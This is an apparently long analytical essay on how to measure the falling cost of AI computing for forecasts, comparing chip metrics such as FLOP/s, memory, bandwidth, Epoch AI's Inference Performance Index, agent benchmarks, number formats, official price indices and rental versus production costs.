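AI developers can, to some extent, substitute one computing resource for another. Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which WEKA, which sells data-storage software, and the cloud company Nebius ran recorded coding sessions on a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. When the server could use only the chips' own memory, 60 per cent of its prompt processing was spent reprocessing context from earlier in the session. Adding a shared store of cheap flash drives made up for the scarce memory and avoided repeated arithmetic, raising output per chip-hour 3.7-fold. A fixed basket would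 miss that gain, so it tends to understate how fast the cost of a given result falls. Substitution also has limits, since a model needs somewhere to keep its parameters whatever the price of memory.

The fourth method prices whole machines. If a task needs amounts R_A, R_M and R_B of the three components, and one chip of type j supplies a, m and b of them at price P, the cost is

min over chip types j of [ P_j × max( R_A/a_j, R_M/m_j, R_B/b_j ) ],

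with the number of chips rounded up. This formula allows no substitution within the task, but it lets the buyer choose the machine. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* gives a suitable case: Llama 3.1 405B, stored with 16-bit numbers, needs about 1,053 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes and an H200 holds 141, so the job takes 14 H100s or 8 H200s. Amazon's guidance, as Nexithon Technologies reports it, puts the cost of an H100 at about 3.0 times that of a small L4 chip, and an H200 at 3.5 times. The H100s therefore cost 42 units and the H200s 28. The H200 is a third cheaper for this job, although it costs 17 per cent more per unit of arithmetic.

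A series built this way moves in jumps. The arrival of the H200 cuts the cost by a third, while a new chip with faster arithmetic but no more memory leaves it unchanged. The formula also assumes a fixed software set-up. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) relaxes that assumption with a model that searches over batch sizes and ways of dividing the work among chips. For each speed of generating tokens for a user, the model finds the lowest cost per token achievable within the limits of arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and latency.

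Pricing whole machines is the best of the four methods for a forecaster who knows the workload, because it uses prices people can actually pay. The fixed basket is a reasonable fallback when the data cover components but not complete machines.

### Putting a price on each component

Nobody can buy an H100's arithmetic without its memory. A fixed basket needs separate prices all the same, so somebody has to infer them. Economists do this with hedonic regression, which compares many products to estimate how much each feature adds to the price. For chips it could take the form

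ln P = β₀ + β_A·ln(arithmetic) + β_M·ln(memory) + β_B·ln(bandwidth) + δ_t.

Here β_M is the percentage rise in price associated with 1 per cent more memory, with other features held constant. The term δ_t has a separate value for each year and tracks the price of a chip whose specifications don't change.

Expensive chips usually have more of everything, so it is hard to separate the effect of each feature on price in the regression. Pairs of chips that differ in only one respect are more informative. IFP, a think tank on technology policy, notes that the H100 and the H200 contain the same logic die, but the H100 has five stacks of high-bandwidth memory and the H200 has six of a more advanced kind. On Amazon's rough figures, 76 per cent more memory and 43 per cent more bandwidth add 17 per cent to the price. That makes the coefficient for memory about 0.27 (ln 1.17 / ln 1.76), which includes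 the effect of the extra bandwidth because the same stacks provide both.

Memory's share is much larger when measured by production costs. On Somala's estimates of component spending, memory made up 83 per cent of the combined cost of memory and logic dies in late 2025. In the example with halving times of two and four years, a bundle with a 27 per cent memory share becomes a hundred times cheaper in 19.5 years, and one with an 83 per cent share takes 25.5 years. One pair of rounded rental costs isn't enough to determine which share is right. But because the choice changes the result by six years, a forecaster needs to say whether the weights come from what buyers pay or from what manufacturers spend.

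A feature's price can also be a poor guide to its usefulness. In Amazon's comparison, the H200 delivers only about 9 per cent more throughput than the H100, while Wing VC cites up to 90 per cent more on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The extra memory is a bargain for buyers running large models but overpriced for those running small models with short prompts.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) applied hedonic methods to AI services instead of chips, using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. When each model's own price was followed from month to month, prices fell by 0.10 log points a year, or about 10 per cent. When model quality was held constant, they fell by 0.73 log points a year, or 52 per cent. The first method misses most of the decline because developers tend to offer better value by releasing new models, not by cutting the prices of old ones. An index that followed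 each chip's own price would likewise miss the gains that come from new chips.

Zhu's results are sensitive to the measure of quality. Excluding benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of the models but moved the index by 0.49 log points a year. In a hedonic index of chips, the choice between peak arithmetic and speed on a real workload could matter just as much.

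### Where the ratio could come from

The oldest candidate ratios come from rules for building a balanced computer. Gene Amdahl, who designed mainframes at IBM, proposed in the 1960s that a machine should have one byte of memory, and one bit per second of input and output, for each instruction it performs per second. Moravec's ratio of one megabyte per million instructions per second is the same memory rule.

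The table compares these rules with the brain, a long-context coding agent and two chips. All figures are for a trillion operations per second, counting each instruction as one operation.

| Source of the ratio | Memory, GB | Bandwidth, GB per second |
|---|---|---|
| Amdahl | 1,000 | 125 (input and output only) |
| Moravec | 1,000 | none given |
| Human brain | 10–100 | 18–640 |
| Coding agent, no context reused | 0.008 | 0.26 |
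| Coding agent, 95% of context reused | 0.10 | 3.3 |
| Coding agent, writing only | 1.1 | 39 |
| H100 | 0.040 | 1.7 |
| GB300 | 0.058 | 1.6 |

The brain's row combines Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with AI Impacts' estimates of the brain's storage and signalling, counting each signal as one byte. The chips' rows use their 8-bit speeds.

The agent's rows start from a request of median length in the AgentX benchmark. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, report that the median request in their tests of DeepSeek V4 had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output, and that systems could reuse stored context for more than 95 per cent of the input. Suppose Llama 3 70B handles such a request with 8-bit numbers. Its record of the context takes up 14.4 gigabytes, and each token at that length needs about 0.37 trillion operations. With 95 per cent reuse, the calculation is:

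- context read while writing: 413 × 14.4 GB ≈ 5,950 GB
- arithmetic: (4,400 new tokens + 413 written) × 0.37 trillion ≈ 1,780 trillion operations
- bandwidth needed: 5,950 / 1,780 ≈ 3.3 GB per trillion operations.

At 35 tokens a second, the minimum speed in Epoch AI's May 2026 model, the writing takes about 12 seconds. Over that time, the arithmetic averages about 150 trillion operations a second and the context occupies 14.4 gigabytes. Dividing 14.4 by 150 gives the 0.10 in the memory column. These figures leave out the model's parameters because many users share them.

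Amdahl's and Moravec's rules both fail this test, because a machine that followed either would have about ten thousand times as much memory as the agent uses. A language model reuses the same stored numbers many times, so an H100 performs about 25,000 operations a second for each byte it holds. AI chips no longer follow Moravec's constant ratio, so forecasters can't rely on tracking speed alone.

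The brain's ratio also includes at least a hundred times more memory than the agent's. One likely reason is that every brain stores its own knowledge, while a data centre keeps one copy of a model's parameters for hundreds of users. If future AI systems learned separately for each user, they would need more memory per user, and their ratio would be closer to the brain's.

Ratios from current models fit much better, but they are unstable. The bandwidth the agent needs per operation varies 150-fold depending on how much context the system can reuse. With no reuse, the agent needs less bandwidth per operation than an H100 offers and is limited by arithmetic, but at 95 per cent reuse it needs about twice what the H100 offers, so bandwidth becomes the limit.

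The amount of memory needed also depends on the model's design. By Epoch's figures, Kimi K2.6 stores about 35 kilobytes per token of context, compared with 164 for Llama. Many layers of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 use a method whose storage, in theory, doesn't grow with the context, according to Quilici and colleagues. Developers have a strong incentive to adopt such designs when memory is expensive, which is another reason to doubt a basket with fixed quantities.

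In principle, the ratio should reflect expected future workloads, since the forecast concerns the hardware that will run transformative AI rather than today's chatbots. Future workloads are also the hardest basis to specify. Longer sessions would raise the memory share, and better compression would lower it. Agents may also need components that the bundle leaves out. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), a benchmark from the University of Edinburgh and Imperial College London, times the whole system because an agent's software tools run on ordinary processors.

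Chip designs could change what the units measure. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of an accelerator from the Korean company FuriosaAI whose basic operation does more work per unit of data than a GPU's, so the two chips' FLOP/s are not comparable. The essay also argues that the bandwidth of memory outside the processor is a much more informative measure for GPUs than for chips that work mostly from memory inside it.

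Buyers of business computers used a more flexible rule. The Next Platform's *We Need A Proper AI Inference Benchmark Test* recounts advice to buy enough memory and input–output capacity for the processor to run at 80 per cent utilisation, so the ratio depended on the workload. A forecaster can likewise choose a workload first and work out the quantities from it. Since the workload is uncertain, two or three baskets are better than one. The agent with 95 per cent reuse is a sensible central case for running AI, and an arithmetic-heavy basket can represent training.

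### Epoch's Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI took this workload-first approach in November 2026, when *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index. The index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. It scores chips by how much of a fixed agent workload they could serve, measured in GB300 equivalents. The workload therefore determines how much each resource counts, so nobody has to choose weights in advance, such as 40 per cent for memory.

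The index replaces a much simpler unit, the H100 equivalent, which Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* defines as a chip's peak 8-bit speed divided by the H100's. By that measure, a GB300 counts as 2.5 H100s. According to Nexithon Technologies, it counts as roughly 25 on the index.

No weighted average of ordinary specifications could produce that result. The GB300 has 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit arithmetic speed, 3.6 times its memory and 2.4 times its bandwidth, so no weighted average of the three can exceed 3.6. Counting the GB300's faster 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 lacks, raises the maximum only to 7.6.

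Extra memory can have a much larger effect than the chips' specifications suggest, because only the memory left after storing the model's parameters is available for users' conversations. Kimi K2.6's parameters occupy about 500 gigabytes when stored as 4-bit numbers. Eight H100s hold 640 gigabytes, which leaves about 17.5 gigabytes per chip for conversations. A rack of 72 GB300s holds 20,700 gigabytes, which leaves about 280 per chip. Each GB300 therefore has 16 times as much room for conversations as an H100, with only 3.6 times the memory.

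Measurements on other chips show the same effect. Quilici and colleagues found that a server of eight B300s could hold about 43 million tokens of DeepSeek V4 context in the chips' memory, against 22 million for eight B200s, although the B300 has only about 50 per cent more memory. Despite this extra capacity, the two servers gave similar performance per dollar over much of the tested range, and the B300 did better mainly at high throughput.

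The index also reflects communication between chips. A GB300 in a 72-chip rack scores about 1.9 times as high as a B300 in an eight-chip server, although both use the same generation of silicon. For Kimi, the larger group would leave about 25 per cent more memory per chip for conversations, because more chips share one copy of the parameters. That gain is much smaller than the difference in scores, so most of the difference probably comes from faster communication and better ways of dividing up the work.

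Li combines the index with chip sales data to estimate that agent capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic. Agent capacity per unit of arithmetic therefore grew 1.8-fold. A partial shift from H100s to GB300s, which do ten times as much agent work per unit of arithmetic, could produce this gain. Suppose, for simplicity, that every chip resembles one of the two, and that the GB300 type supplies a share f of all arithmetic. Agent capacity per unit of arithmetic is then 1 + 9f, relative to an H100. If f rises from 20 to 44 per cent, this increases from 2.8 to 5.0, or 1.8-fold.

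In this example, replacing every remaining old chip would add only another factor of two. The extra growth comes from newer chips replacing older ones, so it would stop once the replacement is complete, unless the next generation brings a similar jump. Li also expects the 4.6-fold pace to slow, and a forecaster who extended it for a decade would be treating the effect of one product cycle as a long-term trend.

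The index has other limits as a cost metric. It measures each chip's performance and does not include its price, so a forecaster still has to divide by the price. It also reflects only agent workloads. Training, or answering short questions with small models, depends less on memory, so the GB300's lead on those tasks should be closer to its lead in arithmetic. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, justify the index by noting that gains in running AI can far exceed gains in FLOP/s. Those gains can also be smaller than gains in FLOP/s, as they probably were before 2023.

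### Checking the index against measured workloads

AgentX, from SemiAnalysis, is one of two benchmarks that now run agent workloads on real hardware. It replays sessions that SemiAnalysis staff recorded while using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The first set contained 393 sessions. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* explains that the test replaces the text but keeps the length of each request, the overlap between requests, the pauses and the launching of helper agents. A valid run lasts at least 15 minutes, and the results include throughput per chip, cost per million tokens and energy per token.

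The research firm Artificial Analysis built its test from agents working on problems in public software projects. According to its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, requests range from about 5,000 to 131,000 input tokens, with a mean of 27,000. The firm keeps the full test set private so that vendors can't tune their systems to it. It reports throughput per megawatt, per chip and per dollar of hourly rental.

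Both benchmarks simulate coding agents, but they imply different component ratios. AgentX's median request is more than three times as long as the AA-AgentPerf average, and a tenth of the requests in its DeepSeek tests exceed 272,000 tokens. A chip with a lot of memory should therefore look better on AgentX. AA-AgentPerf's throughput also includes input tokens that the system only retrieves from storage, so it is not comparable with counts of generated tokens.

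Results from AA-AgentPerf and AgentX support the index's main claim that FLOP/s greatly understate the gain from recent chips. *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* (Mujtaba, 2026) gives AA-AgentPerf figures for the GB300 and the H200. Quilici and colleagues compared the B300 with the H100 on AgentX, using Qwen3.5.

| Comparison | Measure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
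| GB300 to H100 | Peak 8-bit arithmetic per chip | 2.5 |
| GB300 to H100 | Epoch's index, per chip | 25 |
| GB300 to H200 | Agents per chip, AA-AgentPerf | 41 |
| GB300 to H200 | Agents per megawatt, AA-AgentPerf | 24 |
| B300 to H100 | Performance per dollar, AgentX | 12 |

The AA-AgentPerf ratio per chip is higher than the index's, even though its baseline is the H200, a better chip for agents than the H100. The index may therefore be conservative for some workloads. The AgentX ratio is a twelvefold gain per dollar for the B300 in eight-chip servers. Dividing the index's 25 by 1.9 puts that chip at about 13 H100s. If a B300 costs more than an H100, its gain per chip is more than twelvefold, which is in line with the index or above it.

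The measured advantage of newer hardware over older hardware varies greatly with the speed users require. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin system delivers up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on coding agents. Nvidia made the measurement, and 30 times is the maximum. The ratio is always huge at speeds the older system can barely reach, but the gap can nearly vanish at lower speeds. Quilici and colleagues found the older H200 competitive per dollar with the B200 when each served only a few users of DeepSeek V4.

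Performance per chip can also differ sharply from performance per dollar. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) describes a test in which Amazon's chip had 4 per cent higher throughput than Nvidia's but up to 2.28 times the throughput per dollar, although Nvidia's system began answering sooner. For the crossing-date formula, the relevant figure is performance per dollar at a speed fast enough for the AI's intended work.

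Software is the biggest obstacle to using these benchmarks as hardware metrics. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that the company's optimisation system, Maxwell, gave B200s three times the peak throughput they reached with vLLM, a widely used program for running models. The B200s then beat every comparable published GB300 result for the same model. doubleAI sells this kind of optimisation, but independent results also suggest that software has a large effect. On MiniMax M3, B200 and B300 servers beat Nvidia's more expensive 72-chip racks on throughput per dollar. Quilici and colleagues attribute this partly to missing software for the larger groups and to a bottleneck in the program that assigns requests to chips. The index gives the rack a 1.9-fold advantage, so one would expect the opposite order, although the index doesn't account for price.

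Software can also bias the trend, because engineers put most of their effort into new chips. The H100's generation did badly on Kimi K3 partly because nobody had tuned the software for it, and partly because the model is so large (2.8 trillion parameters). A benchmark that moves on to each new model will therefore tend to show old chips getting worse and exaggerate how fast hardware is improving. Epoch's index avoids some of this by keeping the workload fixed. Its growth rate is the safer guide to hardware progress, provided someone keeps checking its ratios against tests in which both chips have well-tuned software.

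## Should a metric keep a long record or match what AI needs now?

Epoch's Inference Performance Index fits the work of today's AI agents much better than FLOP/s does, but it covers only a few generations of chips. Forecasters can trace the speed of 32-bit arithmetic back to 2006 for graphics chips, and much further for computers in general, although AI developers now do most of their arithmetic with shorter numbers.

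A long record mainly helps with the growth rate. With n observations at even intervals over T years, each missing the trend by a typical amount σ (in natural logarithms), the standard error of the growth rate is about

(σ / T) · √(12 / n).

Doubling the length of a series, with the same number of observations per year, cuts this error by a factor of 2.8. Epoch AI's confidence interval for its 32-bit series of 2006–2021 implies that a thousandfold shortfall in hardware would close in 22 to 27 years. Its sales-weighted series covers only twelve quarters and gives a wider range of 14 to 23 years. But the formula assumes a constant growth rate, and the slowdown that Coyle and Hampton found after 2015 suggests that the oldest data may describe a pace that has ended.

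A metric that closely matches AI workloads mainly improves the estimate of the starting point, the amount of useful computing a dollar buys today. A tenfold error in that estimate moves the date by about eight years at 33 per cent growth, which is more than the five-year spread from the long series. Because the starting point c₀ and the growth rate g are separate inputs to the crossing-date formula, a forecaster can take c₀ from current AI chips and g from an older series. That works if the two prices fall at the same pace in the long run, but changes in number formats have made them fall at different rates.

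### Shorter numbers

In its 2023 study, Epoch AI estimated that switching from 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores makes chips roughly ten times as fast. If AI developers made this switch over ten years in which 32-bit speed per dollar grew by 33 per cent a year, they would get a 17-fold gain from ordinary progress and a further tenfold gain from the switch. The combined gain would be about 173-fold, or 67 per cent a year (1.33 × 10^(1/10) ≈ 1.67). The same one-off gain probably explains why AI Impacts found much faster growth for 16-bit arithmetic than for 32-bit.

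Both rates describe the past decade correctly, but they give very different forecasts. A thousandfold shortfall closes in 13 years at 67 per cent a year and in 24 years at 33 per cent. The faster rate can continue only if developers find another tenfold gain from lower precision every decade, and they have few bits left to cut. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes only three halvings, and two more lead to a single bit, which can hold only two values.

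The next table shows how much faster chips run in each format than in their own ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, according to Epoch AI. The last column gives the speed-up if halving the length of the numbers only doubled the speed.

| Tensor-core format | Average chip | H100 | In proportion to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF32 (19 bits) | 5× | 7× | 1.7× |
| 16-bit | 8× | 15× | 2× |
| 8-bit | 13× | 30× | 4× |
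| 4-bit | 18× | no figure | 8× |

Shorter numbers account for a factor of two in the eightfold gain from 16-bit arithmetic. Most of the rest comes from circuits built for matrix arithmetic, which need fewer instructions and move less data between steps. Developers can make the switch to such circuits only once. The average chip then gained a factor of 1.6 from halving the length to 8 bits and 1.4 from halving it again to 4. These last two figures are rough because not every chip supports every format.

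A forecaster who starts from 16-bit prices can still allow for the later formats. If going from 16 to 8 bits doubles the speed, and going from 8 to 4 doubles it again, the crossing comes about five years earlier at 33 per cent annual growth. That adjustment belongs in the starting point, so that it counts only once. It also assumes that the AI works equally well with shorter numbers. Training often uses longer ones to protect accuracy, and a developer who has to build a bigger model to make up for lost accuracy will need more hardware.

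### Carrying a series across the change

Three invented chips, all sold at the same price, show what a forecaster can do when the format changes partway through a series.

| Chip | Year | 32-bit speed | 16-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | none |
| B | 5 | 40 | 320 |
| C | 10 | 120 | 1,280 |

The measured growth depends on the method:

| Method | Calculation | Gain in ten years | Growth, % a year |
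|---|---|---|---|
| Use each chip's best speed | 1,280 / 10 | 128-fold | 62 |
| Keep to 32-bit speed | 120 / 10 | 12-fold | 28 |
| Link the two formats at chip B | (40 / 10) × (1,280 / 320) | 16-fold | 32 |
| Multiply speed by number length | (1,280 × 16) / (10 × 32) | 64-fold | 52 |

An AI developer did gain 128-fold over the ten years, but the linked series is a better guide to the next ten because it leaves out the jump between formats.

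Tracking 32-bit speed throughout is the simplest method and needs no judgement about how to compare number formats. Its weakness is that chip designers stop prioritising 32-bit speed. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, Nvidia's L40 had the highest ordinary 32-bit speed, at about 90 trillion operations a second. The H100 reached only about 66 trillion, although it led in the 16-bit and 8-bit tensor formats. Epoch AI warns that a 32-bit price series is biased against specialised AI chips.

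Linking records in two formats requires at least one chip whose speed is known in both. The H100 is 15 times as fast with 16-bit numbers, while the average chip is only eight times as fast. The choice between these ratios changes the measured gain by a factor of almost two, equivalent to about two years of progress at 33 per cent a year.

Benchmarks raise the same problem. Coyle and Hampton linked the 2000, 2006 and 2017 versions of the SPEC processor tests using machines that had been tested on more than one version. This produces a continuous series, but the measured trend still depends on the test. From 2015 to 2022, computing per dollar grew by about 12 per cent a year on one of the four SPEC measures and fell by 13 per cent a year on another.

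They also had to combine CPUs with GPUs, without data on how much people used each. If GPUs made up 1 per cent of use in 2006 and that share grew by 10 per cent a year, computing per dollar grew by about 4 per cent a year in 2015–2022. If the share grew by 30 per cent a year, computing per dollar grew by 21 per cent a year. A forecaster who links an old technology to a new one therefore needs to know how quickly buyers switched.

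Epoch's 2026 price series and US export rules for AI chips both use Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers or 1,980 trillion with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,840 trillion bit-operations a second in both cases. Nordhaus similarly converted the speeds of older computers to 32-bit units.

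TPP removes the gain from shorter numbers but still counts the gain from specialised circuits. The H100 reaches only about 2,100 trillion bit-operations a second with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the move to tensor cores still counts as a 7.5-fold improvement. TPP can also understate improvement. If a model works as well with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, the shorter format may double the useful work its owner can do, but TPP doesn't count that gain.

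Halving the length of the numbers a chip works with doesn't always exactly double its speed. Nvidia's GB300 runs three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, and Epoch AI's price and performance figures imply that it rated the chip by its 4-bit speed. Rated at 8 bits, the GB300 would offer a third less computing per dollar, after adjusting for number length. The average purchase at the end of 2025 would then score about 1.9 instead of 2.3, and growth between the first and last quarters of the series would be 30 per cent a year instead of 40.

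### How the official chip index went wrong

Statistical agencies have struggled with changing hardware for decades, and the US producer price index for microprocessors is the best-documented case. The Bureau of Labor Statistics compared each model's price with its price a month earlier. This worked while Intel, the dominant producer, cut the prices of old models as better ones came out.

Intel then mostly stopped cutting the list prices of models already on sale. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) found that every desktop model launched in 2000 or 2001 had a price cut within a year, but only about a fifth of those launched in 2010–2012 did. The official index therefore almost stopped falling, however good the new models were. Intel may have been giving large customers discounts that its price lists didn't show.

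Their alternative was a hedonic regression on the prices of recently launched models. One version measured quality by technical features such as the number of cores and clock speed (the number of steps a processor takes per second). Their preferred version used SPEC scores, which come from timing real programs.

| Yearly fall in price, % | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | 48 | 26 | 6 |
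| Adjusted for technical features | 41 | 18 | 14 |
| Adjusted for SPEC scores | 42 | 46 | 42 |

Until 2004 the three methods roughly agreed, so a forecaster at the time would have had little reason to prefer one. Clock speeds then stalled because faster chips produced too much heat, and Intel improved performance by adding cores and redesigning them. The regression on technical features included the number of cores, but its measure of quality still followed clock speed closely and missed most of the improvement. Like clock speed, FLOP/s could track usefulness for decades and then stop doing so without any break in the data.

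Economists at the bureau accepted that the index had missed some quality gains but disputed how large they were. When they reran the preferred regression for 2009–2013, they got a yearly fall of 45 per cent, close to the original. The fall shrank to 30 per cent when they replaced the SPEC score for one task at a time with the score for many tasks at once, and to 9 per cent when they used nine measures of quality. They tried all 512 combinations of the nine, and the single-task score alone gave the steepest fall. They said this was because that score does not capture features buyers pay for, especially extra cores. Byrne and colleagues had reported that the two SPEC scores gave very similar results, so the two groups disagree on a point of fact as well as on method.

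A quality-adjusted price is also different from the performance per dollar that a forecaster needs. In the preferred regressions for 2009–2013, 1 per cent more performance was associated with a 2.6 to 2.9 per cent higher price, so the index treats a doubling of speed as at least a sixfold gain in quality. In the same study's figures, performance rose by about 29 per cent a year after 2004 and the average price of new models fell by about 11 per cent a year, which means performance per dollar grew by roughly 45 per cent a year (1.29 / 0.89). The 42 per cent annual fall in quality-adjusted prices would imply growth of 72 per cent. Coyle and Hampton's estimate for CPUs in 2005–2015, which uses a sample that leans towards servers, is only about half the 45 per cent figure.

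The Bureau of Labor Statistics changed its method with the data for January 2018. According to its *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes* (2018), the bureau now runs a new regression each quarter, using a benchmark score and whichever technical features best predict prices. The features can change every quarter, and chaining the quarterly comparisons together keeps the index continuous. This method is flexible, but the estimates are very noisy. The first, from 81 observations, was a price rise of 0.7 per cent with a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

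In *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*, Adams and Sawyer (2024) tested whether more flexible formulas would do better. They simulated samples of microprocessors based on Intel's real prices and specifications, then compared several indices with results from a simulated population a thousand times larger. In small samples, the simplest regression came closest to every benchmark, even those calculated with a rival formula. Its estimates could be more biased, but they varied less. Forecasters face a similar problem with AI chips because they have only a handful of generations to work with. A somewhat outdated measure with a long record may predict growth better than an ideal one with three data points.

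### Two tests for supercomputers

The TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers uses both kinds of measure. Since 1993 it has ranked machines by LINPACK, a program that solves a huge system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The test has changed little, so a machine from the 1990s can be compared with one from the 2020s. But LINPACK uses each number many times after fetching it from memory, which suits fast processors, while common supercomputing jobs run far below peak speed.

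In 2013 Jack Dongarra, one of LINPACK's creators, and Michael Heroux proposed a second test called HPCG. It solves equations in which most coefficients are zero, so the computer spends much of its time fetching scattered data. Japan's Fugaku scores about 442,000 trillion FLOP/s on LINPACK but only 16,000 trillion on HPCG, less than 4 per cent of its LINPACK score. The rankings also differ between the two tests. Fugaku lost first place on LINPACK in 2022 but kept it on HPCG until 2025.

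Publishing HPCG results beside the old ranking preserved the long record and produced the overlapping data needed to link the two measures. AI forecasters could do the same by reporting both FLOP/s per dollar and a workload-based measure for every new chip. This would take little work because the chips' specifications are already public. However, neither supercomputer test includes prices or resembles the low-precision computation of an AI model.

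### When chip designs diverge

Each of these methods needs a unit that means the same thing on old and new hardware. Farhan Shafiq, a chip engineer, and Katherine Biewer, a researcher on compute governance, argued in 2026 that AI hardware is losing such units. Besides FuriosaAI's accelerator, they point to Groq's chips, which score zero on the usual bandwidth measure because their memory is on the processor. Yet these chips move 150 terabytes a second, compared with 8 for Nvidia's GB200. If a design like this becomes dominant, the history of GPU prices may be a poor guide to what follows.

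Shafiq and Biewer propose a separate model for each type of chip. Each model would identify the design's current bottleneck, track work on removing it, and estimate how fast the design could improve afterwards. Groq's main problem is that memory on the processor is bulky and expensive, so a large AI model needs many chips. Cerebras, which builds processors the size of a whole silicon wafer, is limited by how many its manufacturer can produce. Poor utilisation holds GPUs back most. The models would also cover progress in chip design itself. Nvidia says its software can now adapt a library of standard circuits to a new manufacturing process overnight, a job that used to take eight people about ten months.

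Epoch AI's price series supports part of the complaint. It leaves out Groq and Cerebras because its sales data don't cover them. If either company gained a large market share, the series wouldn't show the change until somebody collected the data.

The proposal's drawback is that it gives up a long series that anyone can test. A design with two or three generations behind it has no reliable growth rate, so the modeller has to guess when engineers will overcome each obstacle. With several designs and several obstacles for each, almost any outcome would fit some version of the model. A single trend line can be clearly wrong, as the superforecasters' price forecasts were. Shafiq and Biewer had not yet published a detailed method when they made the proposal, so there were no forecasts to compare with the trend.

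Nordhaus's series spans many changes in computer design because it measures the price of standard computations, whatever machine performs them. Pricing whole machines for a fixed AI workload would likewise allow a single series to include Groq's chips, without assuming that a FLOP is equivalent on every chip. Shafiq and Biewer expect GPU designs to dominate until about 2028, so their warning matters more for forecasts that reach into the 2040s.

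Testing even a simple price trend requires agreement on what it measures. On the forum LessWrong, shortly before Nvidia launched the H100, one user offered a $1,000 bet that the price of FLOP/s would halve at least every three years for the next six. A sceptic was interested but first wanted to define the operations, the eligible chips and the price, preferably as a standard rental rate that included electricity. They never made the bet. The sceptic later regretted this, saying that the H100 offered almost no more FLOP/s per dollar than the A100. Epoch's TPP figures for early 2023 put the H100 27 per cent ahead.

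If the price of computing halves every three years, FLOP/s per dollar grows by 26 per cent a year. Had past rates continued, the user who offered the bet would have lost on AI Impacts' launch-price series (20 per cent a year) and won on Epoch's series for all GPUs (33 per cent). The result would have been very close on Epoch's series for the best-value GPU of each month, where FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.95 years.

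## Do chip prices show production cost or scarcity?

Anyone settling that bet would have had to choose between purchase prices and rental rates, which began to diverge in late 2025. New chips offered more computing per dollar than ever, while the rent on the three-year-old H100 started to rise. Technical progress lowers the cost of making a chip, but in a shortage the price also depends on how much buyers are willing to pay.

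### From factory cost to hourly rent

A chip's designer pays suppliers the manufacturing cost, and the chip's owner pays the purchase price. Users who don't own chips pay an hourly rent. The full cost of ownership is the purchase price plus the cost of servers, networking, buildings, power and financing.

These can be far apart. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the manufacturing cost of one Blackwell chip:

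| Part of a B200 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 |
| Packaging, which joins the memory to the logic dies | $1,100 |
| Losses from packages that fail testing | $1,000 |
| Two logic dies | $900 |
| Everything else | about $500 |

The dies are cut from a silicon wafer that Epoch AI prices at $17,000. About 65 dies of 800 square millimetres fit on one wafer. If 60 per cent of them work, each good die costs about $440.

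Buyers reportedly pay $30,000 to $40,000 for a B200, so its gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs, is about 80 per cent. The margin also covers research, software and staff, but these take up little of it. In the quarter to October 2026, NVIDIA's operating expenses were $9.2 billion, or 8 per cent of its $115.8 billion revenue.

To compare a purchase price with a rent, the owner has to spread it over the hours that customers pay for. An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If it lasts four years and customers use it 80 per cent of the time, the chip alone costs

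$26,000 / (4 × 8,766 × 0.8) ≈ $0.93 per hour of use.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October, completed rentals from neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in GPUs) averaged $2.74 an hour and the median advertised rate was $3.53. Renting therefore cost three to four times as much as the chip, but ordinary expenses could explain most of that gap. Suppose the owner pays 10 per cent interest, servers, networking and buildings bring the outlay to $50,000 per chip, and the chip draws one kilowatt at 12 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity price implied by Heim's figures.

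| Costs included | Cost per hour of use |
|---|---|
| Chip | $0.93 |
| Chip and financing | $1.17 |
| The same, plus servers, networking and buildings | $2.25 |
| The same, plus electricity | $2.37 |

On these assumptions, which leave out staff, the $2.74 rent is only about 16 per cent above cost. The result depends heavily on the chip's useful life. If the chip stays useful for six years instead of four, the full cost falls to about $1.76 an hour. Owners can count on six years only if customers will still rent old chips. A shortage makes that more likely, so it can lower the hourly cost of ownership while raising the rent.

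### Margins and procurement prices

Nvidia's mark-up was already very large before the latest shortage and has changed little since. A chip designer's price equals its production cost divided by (1 − m), where m is its gross margin. Nvidia's company-wide margin rose from 73.4 to 74.8 per cent in the year to October 2026, so the ratio of its prices to its production costs rose from 3.8 to 4.0. That is an increase of less than 6 per cent, while revenue doubled. Nvidia forecast a margin of 71 to 72 per cent for the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

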